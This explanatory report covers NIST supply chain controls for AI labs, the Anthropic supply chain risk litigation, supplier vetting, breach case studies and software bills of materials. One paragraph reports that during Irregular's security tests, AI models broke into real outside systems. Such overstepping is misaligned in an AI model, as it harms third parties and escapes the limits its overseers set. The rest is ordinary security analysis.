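A buyer who wanted to set SR requirements for AI systems would have to write most of them from scratch, because NIST has not finished its control overlays for AI. An overlay is a set of controls selected and adjusted for a particular kind of system. NIST published a concept paper for the series, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in August 2025.

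According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), the project became COSIS on October 20 because an executive order of September 29 directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Documents already published keep their old titles.

The most complete part of the series so far is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop. It covers predictive AI and uses two examples, a system that forecasts equipment failures from sensor readings and one that screens resumes. NIST lists SR-4 (provenance) and SR-11 (component authenticity) among the candidate controls for this overlay. It describes the list as incomplete and has not yet drafted text for either control.

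SR-11 is already in the moderate baseline, which the outline assumes an organization has in place. SR-4 isn't in any of NIST's baselines, so its inclusion on the list suggests that NIST thinks the origin of components and data deserves more attention in an AI system than in an ordinary one of the same impact level.

The outline also has space under each control for recommended values to fill in its blanks. If the overlay recommended provenance records for model files, training datasets and software packages, a lab would find it harder to defend keeping them only for its servers.

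Labs are more likely to be interested in a separate volume for AI developers, which NIST plans to number NISTIR 8605C. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would map SP 800-53 to SP 800-218A, which extends NIST's secure development practices to generative AI models and identifies the model artifacts that are critical for security, and to a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. NIST says the mapping depends on resources.

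Assuming moderate impact would suit this volume poorly, because an overlay for high-impact training clusters would start without the tamper protection in SR-9. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and says it plans to revisit it.

NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on June 30. On December 2, its project page still listed only the concept paper and the January outline. The developer volume is fourth in the planned order, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027.

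Even the finished overlays will be optional. NIST says organizations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them. The Defense Department's framework under Section 1513 would be an obvious place to make the overlays binding.

### The power to exclude a vendor

The phrase "supply chain risk" became famous in the AI industry in 2026 because the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a federal procurement power against Anthropic. That power lets the government exclude a vendor that it considers a supply chain risk, and it has little to do with NIST's controls.

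Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department wanted permission to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that nobody doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

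The California case depended on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed because it feared attacks through a globalized technology industry. The statute defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a national security system. It lets the secretary exclude a vendor from purchases for such systems, but not cut the vendor off from other agencies or from all defense contractors. Before acting, he must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

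Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that the designation also broke the statute. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that warned of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during operations. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings a customer can't inspect. Lin also noted that the day after the designation, a senior official had written to Anthropic that a deal was very close. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

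On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorized (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

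The case is still open. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, reported on November 20 that the court had not yet decided whether to do so. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

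None of this depended on how Anthropic vets its suppliers or guards its weights. The company already had its clearance and High and level 5 approvals, and the department had not identified it as a supply chain risk before March. A lab could be excluded even if it carried out all 27 SR entries perfectly, and a lab with careless security could keep its contracts.

The designation is also an imprecise security tool. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that, in the California case, the Justice Department told the court that the § 3252 designation would not stop a defense contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. If the fear was that Anthropic might sabotage its model, this leaves an obvious risk, because the model could put flaws in that software.

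The power could still matter for security in a different kind of dispute. If the government had evidence that a lab's suppliers were compromised, it could credibly threaten to exclude the lab, and looking for less intrusive measures would lead it to specific controls. The department could tell the lab to isolate its training jobs or keep provenance records for its models, and exclude it if it refused. Lin found nothing in the record about any less intrusive measures that the department had considered in Anthropic's case.

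### What labs do by choice

No frontier lab appears to have said publicly that it applies the SR family to the systems where it trains its models. Labs mostly publish security certificates for the products they sell. OpenAI's compliance table, for example, is organized by product and audit program.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and tampering and how they incorporate national and international standards. The law leaves the method to the company, so a lab could cite SP 800-53 or use something else. The SL5 Standard, a proposed set of protections against nation-state attackers, is also voluntary.

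If a lab doesn't mention the SR controls publicly, that is weak evidence that it ignores them. Some labs may have equivalent measures under other names, and SR-2 requires organizations to keep their supply chain plans confidential. But outsiders can't tell these labs from ones with no plan. An agency or a large corporate customer could ask to see the plan before buying, and the corporate customer doesn't need a statute to put the SR controls in a contract.

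## How would a lab vet its suppliers under these controls?

A lab that chose to follow these controls would start by listing its suppliers. SP 800-161 (Boyens et al.) calls for a supplier inventory under control SR-13, with an entry for every tier-one supplier, which is roughly any company that has a contract with the lab and could bring in a security risk. Each entry identifies the contract, describes the product or service, names the system that uses it and gives a criticality level. The lab decides where tier one ends and how often to update the list.

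Compiling the list takes some investigation, because staff buy things without telling the purchasing department. The guide extends supply chain policy to purchases on company charge cards, and to non-technical purchases that could expose the organization's information. If a researcher pays $20 a month for a transcription service and uploads recordings of research meetings, the lab might learn only from the card statement that it has a new supplier holding some of its secrets.

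The criticality level comes from RA-9, criticality analysis, which the guide puts before any assessment of suppliers. The guide defines a process as critical if disrupting, corrupting or disabling it would probably damage or stop the organization's mission. It also counts shared defenses, such as identity management, and components with unmediated access to a system as critical.

This definition suits a power company better than an AI lab. Stealing model weights disrupts nothing, and the lab can go on training and answering users the same day. A lab that ranked its suppliers by disruption alone would put a data-labelling firm near the bottom, since it could hire another one within weeks. The guide partly corrects for this by telling organizations to combine criticality with the system's impact rating, which takes leaks into account. A lab can close the rest of the gap by asking what an intruder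 could reach after taking over each supplier, and using the worse of the two answers. The entries might look like this:

| Contract | Supplier and service | System served | If the supplier stopped | If an intruder took it over | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 014 | Cloud operator, computing capacity | Training cluster | Training stops | Possible access to the weights | Highest |
| 022 | Identity provider, staff logins | Nearly all | Staff can't work | Logins that lead to the weights | Highest |
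| 087 | Labelling firm, grading of model answers | Later stages of training | Some weeks' delay | Unreleased outputs and grading instructions | High |
| 131 | Analytics company, website statistics | Customer website | Little effect | Customers' names and email addresses | Moderate |

### Scoring a data-labelling firm

Suppose the lab wants the labelling firm in the table to provide 300 people to compare pairs of answers from an unreleased model and pick the better one. The firm offers to run the work on its own platform, which would store the answers and the lab's grading instructions.

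SR-6 requires regular supplier reviews, and the guide also calls for an evaluation before the contract, as a weighted factor in choosing a supplier. The guide's Appendix E lists 18 baseline risk factors. Six describe the buyer's own situation, such as how much it relies on the supplier and what information the supplier will see. The other twelve cover the supplier and its product, including ownership, finances, staff and security record. NIST wrote the appendix for federal agencies, which have a legal duty to assess supply chain risk, but most of the factors apply equally well to a company. An assessor combines what the lab knows about the purpose of the purchase, what the supplier reports, and outside records.

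For the labelling firm, the most informative findings might be these:

| Appendix E factor | What the lab finds |
|---|---|
| Information and data | The firm would hold every answer, prompt and grading instruction, and keep them for a year |
| Personnel | The firm checks graders' identities but not their previous employers |
| Company information | Two rival labs are also customers, one of them in China |
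| Cybersecurity | The firm has a recent outside audit and no known breaches |
| Supply chain relationships | A staffing agency supplies 40 of the 300 graders, and the firm won't name it |

The Chinese customer would probably attract the most attention in a meeting. NIST cautions that a risk indicator doesn't by itself make a supplier unacceptable, and having Chinese customers is common in the industry. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Mercor, which supplies Anthropic and OpenAI, is planning an office in Asia to win customers there, including Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticized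 Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, and its chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models (Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). The lab would learn more by asking whether the same graders, tasks and instructions serve both customers. A supplier that can't show how it separates its customers' work is a risk even if all those customers are American.

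Appendix E also has a five-level severity scale that suits a lab badly. Levels 3 to 5 cover risks from adversaries that could affect several agencies or national security, Level 2 covers high risks to one agency that involve no adversary, and Level 1 covers everything else. If a foreign intelligence service might raid the labelling firm to learn about an unreleased model, the risk plausibly belongs at Level 4. If an extortion gang might steal the same files, the harm falls on one company, so under the scale's wording the risk belongs at Level 1 with the trivial ones. NIST designed the levels so that agencies would know when to involve a government-wide council, and it expects them to keep their own scoring methods.

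So the lab needs its own risk score. Suppose it rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. This scale and the cutoffs below are examples, not NIST requirements. Before looking at any supplier, the lab's executives decide that a score of 6 or less needs no special approval, 8 to 12 needs a named executive's signature, and 15 or more means the lab rejects the supplier.

The assessor rates the likelihood of a compromise at 4 because the firm would keep a year of valuable files on a platform shared with other customers and an agency it won't name. Impact is also 4, since the files would show what the model can do and how the lab trains it, although they would not contain the weights. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score of 16, and the lab rejects the proposal.

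The lab then makes a counteroffer under which the graders work inside a labelling system that the lab runs, separate from its research network, and the firm keeps no copies. Likelihood stays at 4 because any of 300 people can photograph a screen. Impact drops to 2 because each grader sees only a small share of the answers and an intruder at the firm would find no stored files. The score is now 8, which an executive can approve. The whole reduction comes from limiting what the firm holds, since the firm is no more trustworthy than before.

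These numbers are still guesses. An assessor who liked the firm could have rated the likelihood of the original proposal at 3, for a score of 12, and a busy executive might have signed. Averaging the factors would be worse, because a supplier that scores 5 on one of the twelve supplier factors and 1 on the rest averages only 1.3.

The lab should therefore also set conditions that no score can override. It should refuse this firm if the firm

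- won't identify its subcontractors,
- insists on keeping copies of the model's answers,
- won't promise to report a breach, or
- needs accounts on a network from which someone could reach the weights.

Refusing is much easier with another labelling firm already under contract, which is one practical argument for SR-3(1), the enhancement on diverse sources.

### Writing the contract

SR-5 leaves the choice of buying methods to the lab. For this purchase, it could split the grading between two firms and give each model a code name, so that a leaked task doesn't identify it. The guide's advice on SA-4, the control for the acquisition process, and SA-9, which covers outside services, is more specific about what belongs in a contract. Several of the terms below also come from the personnel controls (PS):

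| Contract term | Control |
|---|---|
| Graders use accounts that the lab issues, during agreed hours and from agreed countries, and the lab logs what they do | PS-6 |
| The firm screens each grader before the lab opens an account | PS-3 |
| The lab owns all prompts, answers and instructions, and the firm neither copies nor photographs them | SA-4 |
| An independent tester examines the firm's systems every year and gives the lab the full results | SR-6(1) |
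| The firm reports a suspected compromise within 24 hours and hands over the affected data within 72 | SR-8 |
| The firm gives notice before a change of ownership | SA-1 |
| The firm names its subcontractors and holds them to all of these terms | SR-3(3) |
| When the work ends, the firm returns or deletes anything it still holds | SA-9(3) |

SR-8 requires notification agreements but sets no deadline, so the lab chooses the 24 and 72 hours itself. The early warning lets the lab close accounts and replace credentials, and the later details about affected data let it work out whom to warn and which secrets to treat as public.

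Requiring a supplier to report breaches of its own systems may not be enough. In August, Martin (2026) reported on Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. During its tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into real outside systems, and a spokesperson attributed all three cases to the same flaw in the test environment. The company would not say whether the flaw had affected other clients. It may have told them privately, but a lab would want a contract that requires the supplier to report any flaw it finds in a service the lab uses, even if the incident involved a competitor.

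PS-7, which covers outside personnel, is the hardest of the personnel controls to carry out. The guide requires contractors with access to an organization's systems to meet the same personnel requirements as its employees. A lab might manage that for 300 graders, but the large labelling firms use many more. A lawsuit over the Mercor breach covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). No lab is likely to investigate tens of thousands of part-time experts as carefully as it would an engineer who works on its weights. It can either use fewer graders for its most sensitive models or arrange the work so that an untrustworthy grader can do little damage.

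SR-3(3) extends the terms to the staffing agency that supplies 40 of the graders. The guide also calls for the lab to research its suppliers' suppliers before signing. But the lab normally can't enforce the firm's contract with the agency, so it depends on the firm to check that the agency screens people.

### What happened at OpenAI, Mercor and Anthropic

Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used the website where OpenAI's API customers manage their accounts. In November 2025, an attacker exported some of Mixpanel's data, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The data included names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account identifiers. In December, OpenAI added that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted the help center. The attacker did not enter OpenAI's systems, and the exposed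 data contained no passwords, API keys or chats.

The attack involved fraudulent text messages to Mixpanel's employees, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*. Under the Appendix E factor on information and data, an assessor could have asked why a company that measured website use needed customers' names and email addresses. That question is better than asking whether Mixpanel trained its staff to spot such messages, which would have revealed little because people at well-trained companies fall for them too. If OpenAI had sent Mixpanel only random identifiers, the attacker would have taken a list of browsers and cities.

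SR-8 also applies to this case. Mixpanel says it detected the attack on November 8, while OpenAI says Mixpanel became aware of it on November 9. Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating, on a date OpenAI doesn't give, and handed over the affected data on November 25. OpenAI published its notice the next day. The attacker had more than two weeks in which they could have sent convincing phishing emails to OpenAI's customers before OpenAI knew exactly whom to warn. A 72-hour deadline for handing over the data would have shortened that period considerably.

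The Mercor breach of spring 2026 came closer to exposing the labs' secrets. Mercor told Nolan that the LiteLLM compromise behind it affected thousands of companies. The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Samples on its leak site appeared to contain Slack messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor has not confirmed how much the attackers took, and reports that they got details of customers' AI projects remain unconfirmed. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* relays reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data.

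SR-6 is the main control for a firm like Mercor. A yearly review would not have caught a malicious package removed within hours of its discovery, but a customer could have used one to learn what data an attacker would get. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, describes at least seven class actions and lists biometric data and computer screenshots among the exposed material. Screenshots taken while a contractor grades an unreleased model contain the model's answers. A customer could have asked about screenshot software before signing and told Mercor to switch it off for the customer's projects.

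SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a group of outsiders used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group had access from April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, and Bloomberg saw a live demonstration about two weeks later.

The most relevant controls are PS-3, on screening, and PS-6, on access agreements. Screening might not have helped, because belonging to a chat group about AI models is not much of a warning sign. Under PS-6, the lab would monitor outside users' access and compare it with what they agreed to, which had a better chance of working. Daily use of Mythos from an evaluator's account for purposes unrelated to the evaluation should look unusual in the logs. The public accounts don't state whether Anthropic noticed this use before Bloomberg contacted the company.

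The Anthropic and Mercor cases may be connected. The group reportedly guessed the model's location using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). If this is right, a leak at a labelling firm helped people misuse an account at an evaluation firm, and neither supplier's assessment would have shown the combined risk. Under Appendix E, assessors should consider how findings about a supplier combine, but a lab also has to consider what an attacker could do with material from two suppliers at once. Anthropic could have stopped relying on the model's location being hard to guess, since any supplier that knew the company's naming habits could reveal them.

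### Can an assessment predict a breach?

In the three breaches, customers would have had to foresee an employee who believed a text message, a poisoned package and a contractor who shared access. A form that the supplier fills in once a year is unlikely to reveal any of these. Three breaches can't show how often vetting works, because nobody reports the breach at a supplier that a lab turned down.

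Research on predicting security incidents is somewhat more encouraging. Commercial security ratings score a company on what outsiders can see of its network. For *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues trained a model on similar signs, such as misconfigured servers and spam coming from an organization's addresses. It flagged about 90 percent of the organizations that later had a publicly reported incident, and about 10 percent of those that didn't.

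Suppose a lab has 500 suppliers, ten of which will have a breach in the coming year. A rating that accurate would flag nine of the ten, along with 49 of the other 490, so about five in six warnings would be false. The lab could still use the ratings to decide which suppliers to examine first, but a warning would be a poor reason to refuse one. Outside signs also miss much of what went wrong in the cases above, and the study used incidents from more than a decade ago.

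Questionnaires can also provide some information. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questions with their later insurance claims. Some answers were associated with fewer incidents, particularly those about hardening (removing unnecessary functions and settings from computers). Multi-factor authentication helped mainly where a company used it for all its important access, which a yes-or-no question would not reveal. A supplier also has more reason to exaggerate its security to a potential customer than to an insurer that may later dispute a claim.

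Defenders of supplier programs reply that the programs serve purposes besides prediction, because a contract can also give the lab notice of problems and leverage over the supplier. The Mixpanel case supports the point about notice. OpenAI received the affected data, warned the people it covered, stopped using Mixpanel and announced stricter requirements for all its vendors.

The evidence on leverage is less clear. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarizes a financial document obtained by The Information. Customers who provide nearly all of a supplier's income ought to be able to insist on almost anything. Meta had not come back by July, but Mercor's revenue was 70 percent higher than a year earlier, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation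 and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was in talks to double its valuation. Perhaps the other labs used their leverage in private and Mercor satisfied them. Or they may have had no other supplier that could do the same work as quickly, in which case the right to cancel would have given them little leverage.

A supplier's notice of a breach also helps little unless the lab acts on it. Anthropic was reportedly investigating the Mercor breach by April 4, three days before it announced Mythos. If Mercor had told Anthropic by then which of Anthropic's working habits the attackers knew about, Anthropic could have put the new model somewhere the attackers would not think to look.

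## What would a lab's component inventory and software bill of materials have to show?

The supplier inventory in SP 800-161 lists companies, so it leaves out any software that a lab installs without a contract, such as the Python package six. SP 800-53 covers such software in CM-8, the component inventory control, which applies to everything in a system regardless of who made it.

If a package registry announces that a version of a popular package was malicious and was available for three hours yesterday, the lab needs to know which of its jobs installed that version, what credentials those jobs held and whether any of them could read the model weights. A good inventory would let it find out within minutes.

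### What CM-8 requires

CM-8 requires an organization to keep an accurate inventory of a system's components, with none missing or counted twice. The organization decides what to record about each component and how often to review the inventory. NIST suggests recording owners, version numbers and licenses for software, and the manufacturer, serial number and location for hardware. FedRAMP used to require a review at least monthly, according to Cloudaware's *CM-8 System Component Inventory (L)(M)(H)*. FedRAMP's current *Configuration Management* listing lets the company set the frequency and refers the company to separate rules on continuous monitoring.

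The organization also chooses the level of detail, which matters more. A lab could describe its training cluster as 4,000 servers, one operating system and "training image, version 42". The training image would be a container image, a bundle of files from which a program runs, and it might hold several hundred Python packages. Every entry would be accurate, and the wording of CM-8 would give an assessor little reason to object. But a search for the malicious package would find nothing, because the inventory doesn't list the packages inside the image.

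Several enhancements make the inventory more useful:

| Enhancement | What it adds | Lowest NIST baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CM-8(1) | An update whenever someone installs, removes or updates a component | Moderate |
| CM-8(2) | Automated upkeep | High |
| CM-8(3) | Automated detection of unauthorized components, and a response such as isolating them | Moderate |
| CM-8(4) | The people responsible for administering each component | High |
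| CM-8(7) | One central inventory for all systems | None |

It is unclear whether CM-8 covers model weights, because NIST describes components as hardware, software and firmware, and a weight file is arguably data. But CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote in 2023 that AI is software and that software inventories should therefore include models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

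CM-12, in the same family, avoids the argument by requiring an organization to document where specified information is, which components process and store it, and who has access to them. A lab that names its weights as the specified information gets a list of every machine and storage system that should hold a copy. It can then compare this list with a detailed CM-8 inventory to find the outside packages that run on those machines.

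### What goes into a software bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is the usual way to extend an inventory to individual packages. Boyens and colleagues discuss SBOMs under both CM-8 and the provenance control, SR-4. They advise organizations to consider producing SBOMs for purchased, open-source and in-house software, and to sign them with a key that others can verify. A lab that considered SBOMs and decided against them would still be following the guidance.

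Boyens and colleagues describe SBOMs as a "complementary, not substitutive, capability". They worry that organizations will neglect vendor assessments and vulnerability management because they believe an SBOM replaces them. They also expect an SBOM to be of little benefit to an organization that can't analyze the data and act on it.

A lab can generate SBOMs for its own code and for the open-source packages it installs, but for purchased software it usually needs the vendor's help. Vendor contracts should therefore require an SBOM for each release. That requirement is harder to apply to online services such as identity providers, whose operators may change the software many times a day. CISA acknowledges that an SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the producer and the customer.

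SP 800-161 refers to a list of minimum elements that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, published in 2021. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which it wrote with 17 American and foreign partners, replaced that list on July 29. The new list has 17 data fields instead of seven:

| | From the 2021 list | New in 2026 |
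|---|---|---|
| About each component | Producer (formerly "supplier"), name, version, identifiers, dependency relationships | Hash value, hash algorithm, license |
| About the SBOM | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, SBOM version, format name, format version, tool name, tool version, generation context |

The generation context records whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build. The timing matters because a list made from source code can differ from one made from the finished program.

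The 2021 list called for only top-level dependencies, the ones declared directly in a project. CISA's new list calls for all components, including transitive dependencies such as the package six. If an SBOM doesn't list a component, the reader should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability in that component doesn't affect the software. An author who leaves a field empty should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. CISA says these recommendations create no new requirements.

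Below is part of an SBOM with an entry for six, the package from the email-sorting project. It uses CycloneDX, one of the two common formats (the other is SPDX), and the hash is shortened:

```json
"components": [
  {
    "type": "library",
    "bom-ref": "pkg:pypi/six@1.17.0",
    "authors": [ { "name": "Benjamin Peterson" } ],
    "name": "six",
    "version": "1.17.0",
    "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "4721f391..." } ],
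    "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "MIT" } } ],
    "purl": "pkg:pypi/six@1.17.0"
  }
],
"dependencies": [
  {
    "ref": "pkg:pypi/python-dateutil@2.9.0.post0",
    "dependsOn": [ "pkg:pypi/six@1.17.0" ]
  }
]
```

These lines fill in all eight component fields. The `purl`, or package URL, is an identifier that programs can look up in vulnerability databases. The last few lines record the dependency that brought `six` into her project.

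If someone took over the six project and published a malicious version, its SBOM entry would still look normal, with a correct hash of the malicious file. An SBOM helps a lab find a bad package once somebody has discovered the problem. A signature on the SBOM shows only that nobody has altered the list since its author signed it. CISA's minimum elements do not cover whether the list is complete.

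### How the formats describe models and datasets

CycloneDX also has component types for models and for data, and SPDX has had similar features since version 3.0. The German cybersecurity agency's SBOM guideline (BSI (2025)) accepts nothing older than that version of SPDX or CycloneDX 1.6. The researcher's finished email sorter might have these entries, with invented names and hashes:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
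  "bom-ref": "email-sorter",
  "name": "email-sorter",
  "version": "1.0",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c51ab..." } ],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "small-open-model", "version": "2.1" }
    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "text-classification",
      "datasets": [ { "ref": "labelled-emails" } ]
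    },
    "considerations": {
      "technicalLimitations": [ "Trained on English emails only" ]
    }
  }
},
{
  "type": "data",
  "bom-ref": "labelled-emails",
  "name": "labelled-emails",
  "version": "2024-03",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c07d88e4..." } ],
  "data": [ { "type": "dataset", "classification": "public" } ]
}
```

The `pedigree` field records the model she started from, and the model card links the finished model to its training data.

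A scanner can produce the entry for the Python package six by reading the files on a machine. It can also compute the hash of a weight file, but it can't reliably tell from that file which emails the model was trained on. That information has to be recorded during training. AIBoMGen, a research tool, does this automatically and signs the result.

Most of the models a lab might download have no such record. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 public models on Hugging Face, out of 2.9 million, that had more than 100 downloads. The study ran a generator from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, on each model. Every resulting document had all the required fields, but those fields cover only the basic structure of the format. Information about limitations and responsible use was weak or missing. A lab that built on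 one of these models would inherit the gaps unless it asked the model's maker for the missing information.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AI systems in May. The list has 50 elements in seven groups, which add to the ordinary SBOM fields. The elements for a model include a hash of the weights, the license, the training techniques and any earlier models the developer fine-tuned or distilled it from. Those for a dataset include its sources, how the developer collected and labelled it, and how sensitive it is. The infrastructure group covers firmware and software libraries and links to a separate hardware inventory.

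The G7 elements are not mandatory. The working group also cautions that an SBOM for AI isn't enough to make a supply chain more secure unless organizations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

The formats don't fit these lists perfectly yet. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for the SBOM-checking tool sbomqs, matches an earlier German list to CycloneDX fields. Details of how a model was created could go either in the model card or in free-form properties, so two labs could put the same fact in different places. NIST hasn't settled the matter for CM-8 either. Its outline for its AI overlays includes six configuration management entries, but not CM-8.

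A complete G7-style record of a frontier model would be valuable to a spy because it could identify the labelling firms, the data sources and the software around the weights. A lab would probably keep the full version internally, protect it under SR-7 and give customers a shorter one, with entries marked "withheld" where necessary. Boyens and colleagues advise organizations to share only the inventory information that each participant in the supply chain needs.

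### What goes missing in machine learning software

Python packages for machine learning often contain compiled code written in other languages. Pillow, a package for handling images, includes a copy of libwebp, a library that reads WebP image files. In September 2023, a critical flaw in libwebp became public after attackers had exploited it. A lab whose SBOM listed Pillow but not libwebp could have searched it for libwebp, found nothing and wrongly concluded that the lab was safe. The mistake would have mattered most to a lab that trained on images from the web, because its training jobs would have used libwebp to open untrusted files.

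PEP 770, a Python standard accepted in April 2025, addresses this problem. It reserves a folder inside each package where its builders can put an SBOM of everything they bundled. A scanner can then list libwebp alongside Pillow. But the folder is optional, and the standard doesn't add SBOMs to packages published earlier. For components that no SBOM lists, CISA suggests tools that analyze the compiled files. These tools look for traces of known libraries and can miss a modified copy.

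PyTorch depends on Nvidia's CUDA libraries, many of which Nvidia distributes only as compiled files. An inventory can record the name, version and hash of such a library, but the lab has to rely on Nvidia for a list of what is inside. The usual setup also keeps part of the GPU driver on the server and makes it available to the container at startup, so an SBOM of the container image omits software that runs with very high privileges.

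SP 800-53's enhancement CM-7(8) prohibits compiled code that comes without source code or from a source with limited or no warranty, unless there is a compelling operational need and a senior official approves. Read literally, it would cover Nvidia's closed libraries and also PyTorch, because open-source licenses usually disclaim any warranty. No NIST baseline includes it. A lab that adopted it would have to approve many exceptions for its training software, but the approvals would at least record which files it had decided to trust without inspecting their contents.

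Developers build container images in layers, each of which can add new files and change or hide files in the layers below. They often copy in a finished program without the package records that a scanner reads, or delete those records to make the image smaller. If someone puts a cloud credential in one layer and deletes it in the next, a scanner that looks only at the final set of files will miss it, but anyone who downloads the image can still extract it.

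Some software arrives only after the job has started, so an earlier scan of the container image can't include it. For example, a researcher may install a package from a notebook, a startup script may fetch the latest version of a tool, or a downloaded model may bring its own loading code.

### How accurate SBOM tools are

SBOM tools also miss ordinary packages. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) compared the SBOMs that GitHub generates with those from Syft, Trivy and Microsoft's SBOM Tool, using 10,000 popular GitHub repositories, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. GitHub's SBOMs generally listed more dependencies than those from Syft and Trivy, but none of them met the 2021 minimum, because they lacked the supplier's name.

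Bhuiyan and colleagues also found that GitHub's SBOMs include transitive dependencies only when the SBOM gives a version for the package that requires them. If the email-sorting project listed Datasets without a version, its SBOM could therefore leave out pandas, python-dateutil and six.

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) checked SBOM tools against a set of known dependencies. GitHub's tool detected 58.5 percent of packages, and cdxgen, the next best, detected 43 percent. The two tools agreed on only about a third of the Python packages. Some of the apparent errors may come from disagreement about how many layers of transitive dependencies a list should include.

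Python dependencies are hard to inventory partly because projects can declare them in several ways. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) found tools that ignored pyproject.toml, the file newer projects use, and tools that inferred versions inaccurately. The tools also gave no warning when a list might be incomplete. Even an accurate tool can't always determine versions from source code, because a requirement like "pandas, version 2 or later" can install a different version depending on the day. According to *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024), most tools read only the files that declare dependencies, while cdxgen tries to recreate the installation.

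A lab can do better than these figures suggest by scanning the finished container image, where the scanner can read the exact version that Python normally records for each package it installs. The lab could also fix every version in advance in a lock file, which lists the exact packages the installer must use. Neither method would reveal a library bundled inside Pillow.

CISA is more optimistic about accuracy. In explaining its update, it says SBOM tools have improved so much since 2021 that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". That is hard to reconcile with a best detection rate of 58.5 percent. Suppose 30 of a lab's projects use a package that turns out to be malicious, and the lab searches SBOMs that GitHub made from their source code. If the errors are spread evenly, the lab would find about 18 of the projects and miss 12. An engineer who followed CISA's rule and treated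 a missing entry as proof of safety would take no action on those 12.

### A 20-minute build job

Even a perfect scanner can list only what exists when it runs. Suppose a lab inventories its running machines once a day. A build job starts a fresh virtual machine, installs some packages, compiles a library, uploads the result and deletes the machine, all in 20 minutes. If the inventory's timing is independent of the job's, the chance that the job is running during the inventory is 20 minutes out of the day's 1,440, or 1.4 percent.

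| Time between inventories | Chance of catching one 20-minute job |
|---|---|
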